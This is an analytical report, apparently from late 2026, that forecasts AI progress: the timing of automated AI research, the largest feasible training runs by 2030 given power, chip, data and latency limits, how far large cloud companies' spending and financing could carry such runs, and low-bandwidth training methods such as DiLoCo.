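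All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence as defined here. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, gives a median date of February 2027. If the forecast is right, there would be little time to build new data centres between AGI and superintelligence, so most of the improvement would have to come from algorithms and from chips that already exist or are on order.

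### Objections to the forecast

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that extra compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but experiments use compute too. If algorithms improved three times faster while labs had four times the experiment compute they would otherwise have had, the labour needed in Cotra's calculation would fall from nine times as much to a little over twice as much. The speed-up would then depend on hardware much more than the forecast assumes.

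*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success at 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. Real work is messier than a test, which is a problem for the forecast because METR's main published measure of the speed-up also comes from benchmarks, although the staff reports of faster work don't depend on them.

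The speed-up does count against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast, which some economists' models ruled out. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. The table above shows why it is hard to tell yet whether it will. With ten times the labour, research is 2.3 times faster if σ is 2/3 and 4.3 times faster if σ is 2, a difference well within the uncertainty about Anthropic. With 100 times the labour, research would be 3.3 and 30 times faster, respectively.

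Even fully automated AI research might not lead quickly to superintelligence. Tadepalli notes that METR studied only AI research, whereas people who expect superintelligence to take longer usually think the delay will come afterwards, for example in collecting data from other fields. An AI could design excellent training methods and still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, which more chips would not speed up.

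## How large can a single training run get by 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Since then, the supply of chips and power has grown about as fast as that forecast needed, or faster. The largest training runs may have grown more slowly.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the growth came from more chips, better chips and longer training.

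Outsiders know less about the models that came after Grok 4. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, so a model with better algorithms can look like one trained with more compute. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. If that is right, the record for training compute rose less than threefold in about a year. One possible reason is that companies were spending their compute on experiments to find better training recipes before committing to a very large run. Grok 4 was a discouraging example of such a run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals.

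The hardware for much larger runs already exists. In September 2026 the most powerful data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity for its computing hardware. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, overtook it in October with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

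Colossus 2 still has the most computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page puts it at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, although the *Trends in AI* dashboard gives 1.5 million. At the lower figure, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, the site does about 9 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. It could complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 17 days, or one of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped Google-designed TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, and there are signs that it is slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before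 sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

### Four limits

Epoch's 2024 study considered four limits that could stop training runs from growing. The ranges are 80% intervals for the largest run each limit would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several US sites together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
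| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected power to bind first and chips second.

### Power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, bringing the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, so that run needed about 27 MW.

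A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to do four times as many operations per watt by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (GW). US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024, mostly for purposes other than AI.

Epoch thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW by 2030. New Carlisle has already passed 1 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Growth from New Carlisle's present capacity to Fairwater's planned capacity would be slower, doubling about every 17 months, but at that pace the record would still pass 5 GW in 2030. Companies still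 have time to start a 5 GW site, because gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build.

Plans change, though. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Epoch estimated how much power a run spread over several sites could use, starting from the 40 GW of data centre capacity in the US. At 15% growth a year, that would become about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of this and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives 8 GW. Given the uncertainty about each step, Epoch's range was 2–45 GW. The sites would also need fast connections between them, but Epoch expected those to be much easier to get than the power.

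The 30 GW projection for AI now looks too low. It assumed growth of 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which would have given about 8 GW by mid-2026. By then AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, and American companies owned most of the chips. Three American sites, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate in Abilene, together had 2.8 GW of IT power in November 2026, more than all the AI data centres in North America had at the end of 2023.

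The efficiency forecast has been accurate so far. Colossus 2 has about 850 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,370 for the H100 systems in the study. That makes it 1.6 times as efficient, which matches two years of the forecast 28% annual improvement.

The grid was Epoch's main reason for caution. A new transmission line takes about ten years, and a new power plant in the US had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch therefore assumed that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast. Some companies have avoided the wait by generating their own power. xAI, for example, installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW, the largest of which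 would be multi-gigawatt sites with their own off-grid supply. Many of these may never be built, but any that are could let power supply grow faster than Epoch assumed.

### Chips

In 2024, the main bottlenecks in making AI chips were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Silicon production was less of a constraint. Nvidia's expected output of 2 million H100s that year would have used only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them.

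Epoch projected from manufacturers' plans that chip output would grow by 30–100% a year and chip speed by 44% a year. Together, these mean that each year would add 1.9 to 2.9 times as much computing power as the year before. The actual rate since 2024 has been 2.5 times, in the upper half of that range.

In the median projection, a single developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months. Epoch AI assumed this developer would use 26% of the world's chips for the run, so the world would need nearly 400 million. The total was 20 million at the end of 2025 and would have to grow 1.8-fold a year to get there by the end of 2030, compared with 2.6-fold in a recent year. Epoch's chip counts could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but over five years that would change the required annual growth rate only slightly.

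The 26% share is harder to defend. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but it also uses its chips to run its own products and rents some to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the compute in operation at the end of 2025 at 10–15%, including research and running its models for customers. Final training runs have been a small part of what companies spend on research compute. If a developer had 12% of the world's chips and used a fifth of them for its largest run, that run would use 2.4% of the world's chips instead of 26%, and the median would fall from 9 × 10²⁹ to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is a limit on what companies are likely to do. They could use a larger share, and a company that believed one huge run would produce AGI might well do so.

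Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. Training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a developer would do better to start later. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

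After that, a run can grow faster than the world's chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. From 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, growth of 2.6-fold a year would give about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030, and fivefold growth would give 8 × 10²⁹. Epoch's central figure lies between the two. The share has plenty of room to rise at first, since the 2026 run would occupy Colossus 2 for less than three weeks.

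### Data

The rule C = 6ND estimates training compute C, in FLOP, from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it becomes C = 0.3D². The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, over 30 times the largest known training set of 2024. Training on all of it once would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the web is likely to hold even in 2030, when Epoch expects it to be 50% larger.

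Epoch filled the gap with images and video. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, together they add some 400 trillion tokens. But the right figure could be anywhere from 2 to 290 tokens, and nobody knows how much a model learns about a subject like law from videos. This is why the data range is so wide. For the upper end, Epoch took high estimates for both text and video, assumed that both would double by 2030, discarded 80% as low-quality, and assumed that the model would train on the rest ten times.

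The forum post is more pessimistic. Its author expects a model trained in 2028 on 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to need 4.5 times as much data as it will have. This is one person's calculation, but if it is right, the shortage would begin below the low end of Epoch's range.

Epoch left out synthetic data, which is text that models write for other models to learn from. It estimated that producing a good synthetic training set might take about as much compute as training on it. The idea is that a model that uses ten times the usual compute to reason step by step writes about as well as a model trained with ten times the compute would without such reasoning. The larger model can then learn from the smaller model's answers. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can discard wrong answers.

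Reinforcement learning has since become a major use of training compute, and there too the model generates most of the data it learns from. The supply of web text therefore limits pretraining much more than it limits total training compute. A run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with far less than 800 trillion tokens of human text, but the Chinchilla law would no longer predict the resulting model's performance.

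### Delays and data movement

More chips can't speed up training without limit, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A model processes its training text in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one before starting the next. Within a batch, each layer has to wait for the previous layer's results. Even if the arithmetic took no time, signals between chips would take a few millionths of a second at each step.

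Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph turned this into a formula, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so with B tokens per batch it goes through 20N/B batches. In each batch, every layer needs two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, with a delay t after each. With n layers, the delays add up to 80Nnt/B. They have to fit into the training time T, so

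N ≤ TB/(80nt).

A three-month run with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and delays of 9 microseconds could train a model of at most about 400 trillion parameters, which would take 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This limit is called the "latency wall", and adding more chips cannot raise it. Epoch's 2024 study used larger batches and longer runs, but also longer delays between servers, and found a similar range, shown in the table.

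As a cluster grows, training becomes inefficient long before it becomes impossible. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second but read only about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second from its memory. Each parameter takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, so the chip has to use each parameter it reads on about 330 tokens, or it will spend more time reading than calculating. A batch of 4 million tokens can be split into about 12,000 groups of that size, so up to about 12,000 chips can work in parallel by dividing the text and the layers among themselves. Beyond that, several chips have to share each matrix multiplication and exchange results after every one or two multiplications. As more chips are added, each chip's share of a multiplication shrinks and the exchanges take up more of the time.

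Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this in more detail, with batches that grow as models do. They found that three-month runs start to lose efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model with about 15 trillion parameters. Colossus 2 could do about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, so the largest sites are within a factor of three of that point.

Larger batches would raise this limit most, but beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, adding more text to a batch hardly improves the update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that this size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that it grows faster. Under their rule, training starts to lose efficiency at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the rule allows batches of about 100 million tokens, not far from the 60 million that outsiders believe OpenAI used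 for GPT-4.

Longer runs help too. A nine-month run needs a third as many chips as a three-month run of the same size. It also raises the latency wall ninefold, because the largest possible N grows in proportion to T, and compute grows with the square of N. Models with fewer layers would have fewer delays, but there is little published research on how shallow a very large model can be.

Better hardware is a less certain remedy. The H100 reached its limit at a smaller scale than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic had improved more than its memory and connections. Newer chips may have reversed this. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Better memory and connections could explain part of the difference, but the first figure is about running models rather than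 training them, so it is weak evidence. Latency also improved more slowly than any other aspect of chip performance between 2017 and 2024, and faster memory does not shorten the time a signal takes to travel between servers.

The 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP limit therefore probably won't stop runs from growing before 2030. At worst, a company that went past it would waste a growing share of its chips.

### Which AGI estimates are within reach?

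Epoch's overall range for 2030 was about 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the evidence since 2024 gives little reason to change it. Taken at face value, the central figure of 2 × 10²⁹ meets few of the estimates for AGI or transformative AI. It falls within Barak's guess of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ for an above-average remote employee and exceeds Cotra's smallest anchor, which is based on one human lifetime, at 10²⁸ FLOP. Barnett's personal estimate is 500 times as large as the central figure, and Davidson's median for AGI is five million times as large.

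Those estimates are for the algorithms of their time, but a run in 2030 would use better ones. The table adjusts the estimates for algorithmic progress up to 2030, using two of the measured rates, 1.57 and 2.8 times a year.

| Estimate | As published (FLOP) | In 2030, at 1.57 times a year | In 2030, at 2.8 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks | 10³² | 10³⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
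| Barnett, transformative AI | 10³² | 4 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Direct Approach with refitted constants, upper bound | 3 × 10³² | 8 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's likeliest anchor, transformative AI | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³² | 10³⁰ |
| Davidson, AGI | 10³⁶ | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |

At the slow rate, only the first of these falls within the 2030 range, near its top. At 2.8 times a year, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough for the first three, and a run near the top of the range would reach Cotra's most likely anchor. At tenfold a year, Epoch's best guess for recent progress, every figure in the table would fall to 10²⁶ FLOP or less, below what xAI used for Grok 4. But the rate would have to hold for seven to ten years, and nobody has shown that it can.

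Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP needs no such conversion, because it already assumes algorithms that nobody had invented in 2023. Only the low end of that estimate is within reach by 2030. Davidson's figure for AGI remains more than ten times too large for even the biggest run projected for 2030, unless algorithms improve faster than 2.8 times a year.

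## Does the spending of the large cloud companies buy enough compute?

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 would need funding as well as enough chips and power. The most likely funders are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, which expect to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026 on lasting assets, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Spending all of that on one run would buy roughly 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but most of it goes to other things, and three of the four companies now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

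### What the companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That is about five sixths of what they spent in all of 2024.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | 118% | about $220 billion |
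| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | 114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about 30% | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | 80% | $135–145 billion |

In January the forecasts for the year totalled about $640 billion. Only Microsoft has lowered its forecast since the summer, by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries from outside suppliers. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the "hyperscalers", the industry's name for the largest cloud companies, rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is a little higher than the four companies' own forecasts.

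Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) gives $300 billion for Alphabet in 2027, but the company has promised details only with its next results. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026. Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion in that quarter to meet its forecast. If they only kept up that pace, Microsoft and Meta would each spend about $200 billion in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a total of a trillion dollars.

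### How much compute does a dollar buy?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $30 billion to build and could train a model with about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The largest sites of late 2025 did about 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, so the run would take just under four months. The midpoint of the 2026 spending forecasts, $730 billion, would pay for 24 such sites, which together could do about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in one run of the same length.

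The $30 billion figure above covers the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power: $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, cooling, land and other items. A gigawatt of total power costs less, because some of it goes to cooling and other overheads instead of servers. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the broker Bernstein puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $35 billion and Nvidia puts it at $50–60 billion. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is looking ahead to later chips, which would cost more per gigawatt but also do more computation.

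Newer sites already give more compute for the money. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of server power and would cost about $42 billion at Epoch AI's typical price. In the same four months, it could do about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. That is twice the 2025 figure, although part of the gain comes from assuming 40% utilisation instead of 30%.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That rate, which comes to 2.3 million chips a year, allows a rough check. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for 65% of the company's capital spending in the third quarter. If the same share holds for the year, AWS will spend about $143 billion, enough for 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the Colossus 2 price. The chips would then average about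 1.7 H100-equivalents each, or less if some of the money went to ordinary servers. That is plausible, since Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3.

### How much of it could go into one run?

Some of the spending is not for AI. Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and all the cloud companies buy servers for uses such as storage and databases. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) estimated that about 75% of the spending planned by these four companies and Oracle was for AI.

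The companies also pay for buildings that will house chips they haven't bought yet. Their spending figures need almost no further correction for this, because the cost of a complete site already includes its building. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking and 35% on data centres. The split is nearly the same in Epoch AI's figures for a typical site, at 68% to 32%.

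Competition makes a much bigger difference. According to Quartz (2026), five gigawatt-scale data centres are due to open in 2026, each run by a different company. AI developers can rent from several owners at once, as Anthropic does, but their chips are then at different sites, which they would have to connect to use all the chips for one training run.

Each company also needs most of its AI chips to serve users and run experiments. Companies don't publish the split, so the calculation again allots a fifth of one company's chips to the largest training run, which may be too many.

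| Step | Multiply by | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All 2026 spending, at late-2025 prices | | 7.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Only the part for AI | 0.75 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |
| One company instead of four | 0.25 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| A fifth of that company's chips | 0.2 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Hardware as good as Colossus 2 | 2 | 5.5 × 10²⁷ |
| A run of nine months instead of four | 2.3 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

One year's spending by the average company of the four could therefore support a training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP without taking over most of its business. Chips bought in earlier years would add to this. The largest models of 2026 probably used about a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP, so money didn't limit their size.

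### What would larger runs cost?

The price of a run depends on whether the developer has to buy the hardware or pays only for the months it uses it. Chips last for years, so a company that buys them for one run can use them afterwards for other work. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of server power costs $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, maintenance, taxes and the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, such a site does about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, so 10²⁸ FLOP costs just under $3 billion.

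| Run (FLOP) | Buying late-2025 hardware for a four-month run | Buying 2026 hardware for a nine-month run | Using 2026 hardware only for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | $100 billion | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| 10²⁹ | $1 trillion | $200 billion | $28 billion |
| 10³⁰ | $10 trillion | $2 trillion | $280 billion |
| 10³² | $1,000 trillion | $200 trillion | $28 trillion |

The last column shows the owner's cost, and a developer that rents would also pay the owner's profit. The owner's cost depends on how long the chips stay useful. The yearly cost of the site rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven, so a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would cost from $23 billion to $43 billion.

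Any of the four companies could afford a run of 10²⁸ FLOP today. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would require hardware that costs about as much as Amazon spends in a year, but the run would use up $28 billion of the hardware's value, which is less than Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter alone ($40.6 billion). Buying the hardware for 10³⁰ FLOP would take nearly three years of the four companies' combined spending at the 2026 rate.

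Matthew Barnett's central estimate is that training transformative AI with 2023 algorithms would take 10³² FLOP. The large cloud companies could not afford a run of that size on any of these terms, so if the estimate is right, transformative AI would be affordable only with better algorithms.

Better chips help too, but more slowly. Epoch expects compute per watt to improve by 28% a year. If compute per dollar improves at the same rate, a dollar will buy 2.7 times as much compute in 2030 as in 2026. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* quotes an Epoch AI finding that performance per chip has been rising 1.6-fold a year. If chips kept improving at that rate without becoming more expensive, a dollar would buy 6.6 times as much, but new chips usually cost more than the ones they replace. ITPro also reports a projection that a single data centre could cost $200 billion within a few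 years. With compute per dollar improving at 28% a year, a data centre at that price in 2030 could do about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months, slightly more than Epoch's central projection for the largest training run.

### Can the companies keep paying?

Until recently the companies paid for nearly all of this from their own profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, according to The Decoder.

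By the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded their operating cash flow. The four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash flow outflow of $42.4 billion over those 12 months, even though its operating cash flow had grown 29%.

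Alphabet's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow for the quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). During the quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June. The quarter makes Alphabet's position look somewhat worse than it is, because the company also paid a European fine and built up a stock of TPU systems to sell. Its operating cash flow grew 13% over the first nine months of the year.

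Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin fell from 40% to 20% in a year. AI was only part of the reason, since an $18 billion legal settlement with nearly all US states also reduced its profit. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting stock to raise cash, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

Some of the cost has yet to reach reported profits. Companies spread the price of a server over its useful life, which Alphabet estimates at about six years. At the latest rate, one quarter's spending on servers and networking alone therefore adds about $1.4 billion to Alphabet's quarterly costs for the next six years. Its depreciation rose 49% in the year to the third quarter, while its capital spending rose 114%, which means much of the increase in depreciation is still to come.

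The companies have also committed to large amounts of future spending. Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). PIMCO, an investment firm, counts $822 billion of future lease payments that the large cloud companies have agreed to but not yet recorded on their balance sheets. These contracts make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but they leave the companies more exposed if demand weakens.

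### Is the demand real?

The case for continued spending is that customers are buying capacity as fast as the companies can add it. In the third quarter AWS revenue grew 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and Amazon projects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, with a profit margin of 36%. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release reports that revenue from the Azure cloud grew 48% and that business customers had signed contracts for another $677 billion of products and services, 73% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeds supply, and she expects the company's free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 fiscal year.

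The weak point is that some of those customers are AI developers, which are among the largest buyers of cloud computing and have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has future commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. They include at least $44.9 billion for Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. If all its commitments ran over the same period, they would average almost $140 billion a year, about twice its annualised revenue.

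Anthropic's revenue could still grow enough to cover its commitments. Revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, and the operating loss for the quarter was only $567 million. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, so the commitments look reasonable if growth stays near that rate, but ruinous if it stops soon.

Some cloud companies also own shares in their customers. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. If an AI developer's revenue disappoints, a cloud company could lose both a customer and part of its investment. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in November 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).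 The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

Investors have become choosier. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its results, cutting its market value by $500 billion, while Microsoft's shares rose after its results. Investors complained mainly about slower growth in Alphabet's search business, which provides much of the cash for its data centres. A company that depends on selling shares and bonds can't ignore such reactions for long, although one bad week is little evidence that it is running out of money.

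### How much would a slowdown matter?

In the analysts' forecasts that Vanguard collected, spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays almost flat until 2030. Total compute would still grow rapidly, because each year's chips add to those already installed and provide more compute per dollar than the previous year's. The table assumes a 28% improvement each year. Spending forecasts can also be far too low. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts in January expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for 2026, and by July they expected about $730 billion.

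| Year | Spending | Compute per dollar, relative to 2026 | Equivalent at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 1.0 | $0.8 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.3 | $1.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6 | $2.0 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1 | $2.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 2.7 | $3.2 trillion |
| Total | $5.4 trillion | | $9.7 trillion |

At 2026 prices, $9.7 trillion of hardware could do almost 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in nine months. If three quarters of the spending is for AI, five companies share it equally and one of them puts a fifth of its chips into a single run, that run could reach about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is close to Epoch's central projection for 2030, which is based on chips and power instead of dollars.

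If companies could instead no longer get financing, and spending fell in 2027 to its 2025 level of $416 billion a year, the same calculation gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest run in 2030, a 2.5-fold reduction. Estimates of how much compute AGI needs differ by far more than that. The share of its chips that a company is willing to risk on one run matters more than the fall in spending. If a company short of cash cut that share from a fifth to a fiftieth, the largest run would shrink another tenfold, to about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

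## How can a model be trained over slow connections?

The largest training runs use one data centre, or a few with dedicated fibre between them, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data at every training step. Machines with different owners usually have only ordinary internet connections, which are thousands of times slower. To train a model over these connections, the machines have to exchange data less often or send much less each time.

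The simplest way to divide the work is data parallelism. Each node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. It uses that text to compute a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each parameter. The nodes then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical.

Epoch AI calculated how long exchanging gradients would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Each gradient contains 671 billion 32-bit numbers, and a node would need about eight days to send one and receive one. DeepSeek-V3 read 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, so it needed about 235,000 training steps. Exchanging gradients after every step would take about 5,000 years in total. The model could have at most about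 600 million parameters if each exchange had to finish in ten minutes.

### DiLoCo: training alone for hundreds of steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each node train alone for hundreds of steps before it synchronises with the others. With R nodes, one round works like this:

1. Every node starts from the same shared parameters, θ. Node i trains on its own text for H "inner steps", after which its parameters are θᵢ.
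2. The node calculates how far its parameters have moved: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
3. The nodes exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R)/R.
4. An "outer optimiser" updates the shared parameters: m ← βm + Δ, then θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm).

The inner steps use AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. The outer optimiser adds momentum (m), a running total of the differences from earlier rounds that gives older rounds less weight. The best settings were α = 0.7 and β = 0.9.

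Suppose a parameter starts a round at 1.00, and two nodes move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. In the first round m is also 0.08, so the shared parameter falls by 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 0.11, further than either node moved it. If the average difference is 0.08 again in the next round, the parameter falls by 0.15. Momentum therefore speeds up a parameter's change when the nodes keep moving it in the same direction. Averaging the nodes' parameters without momentum worked much worse.

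With 500 inner steps, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example become about ten.

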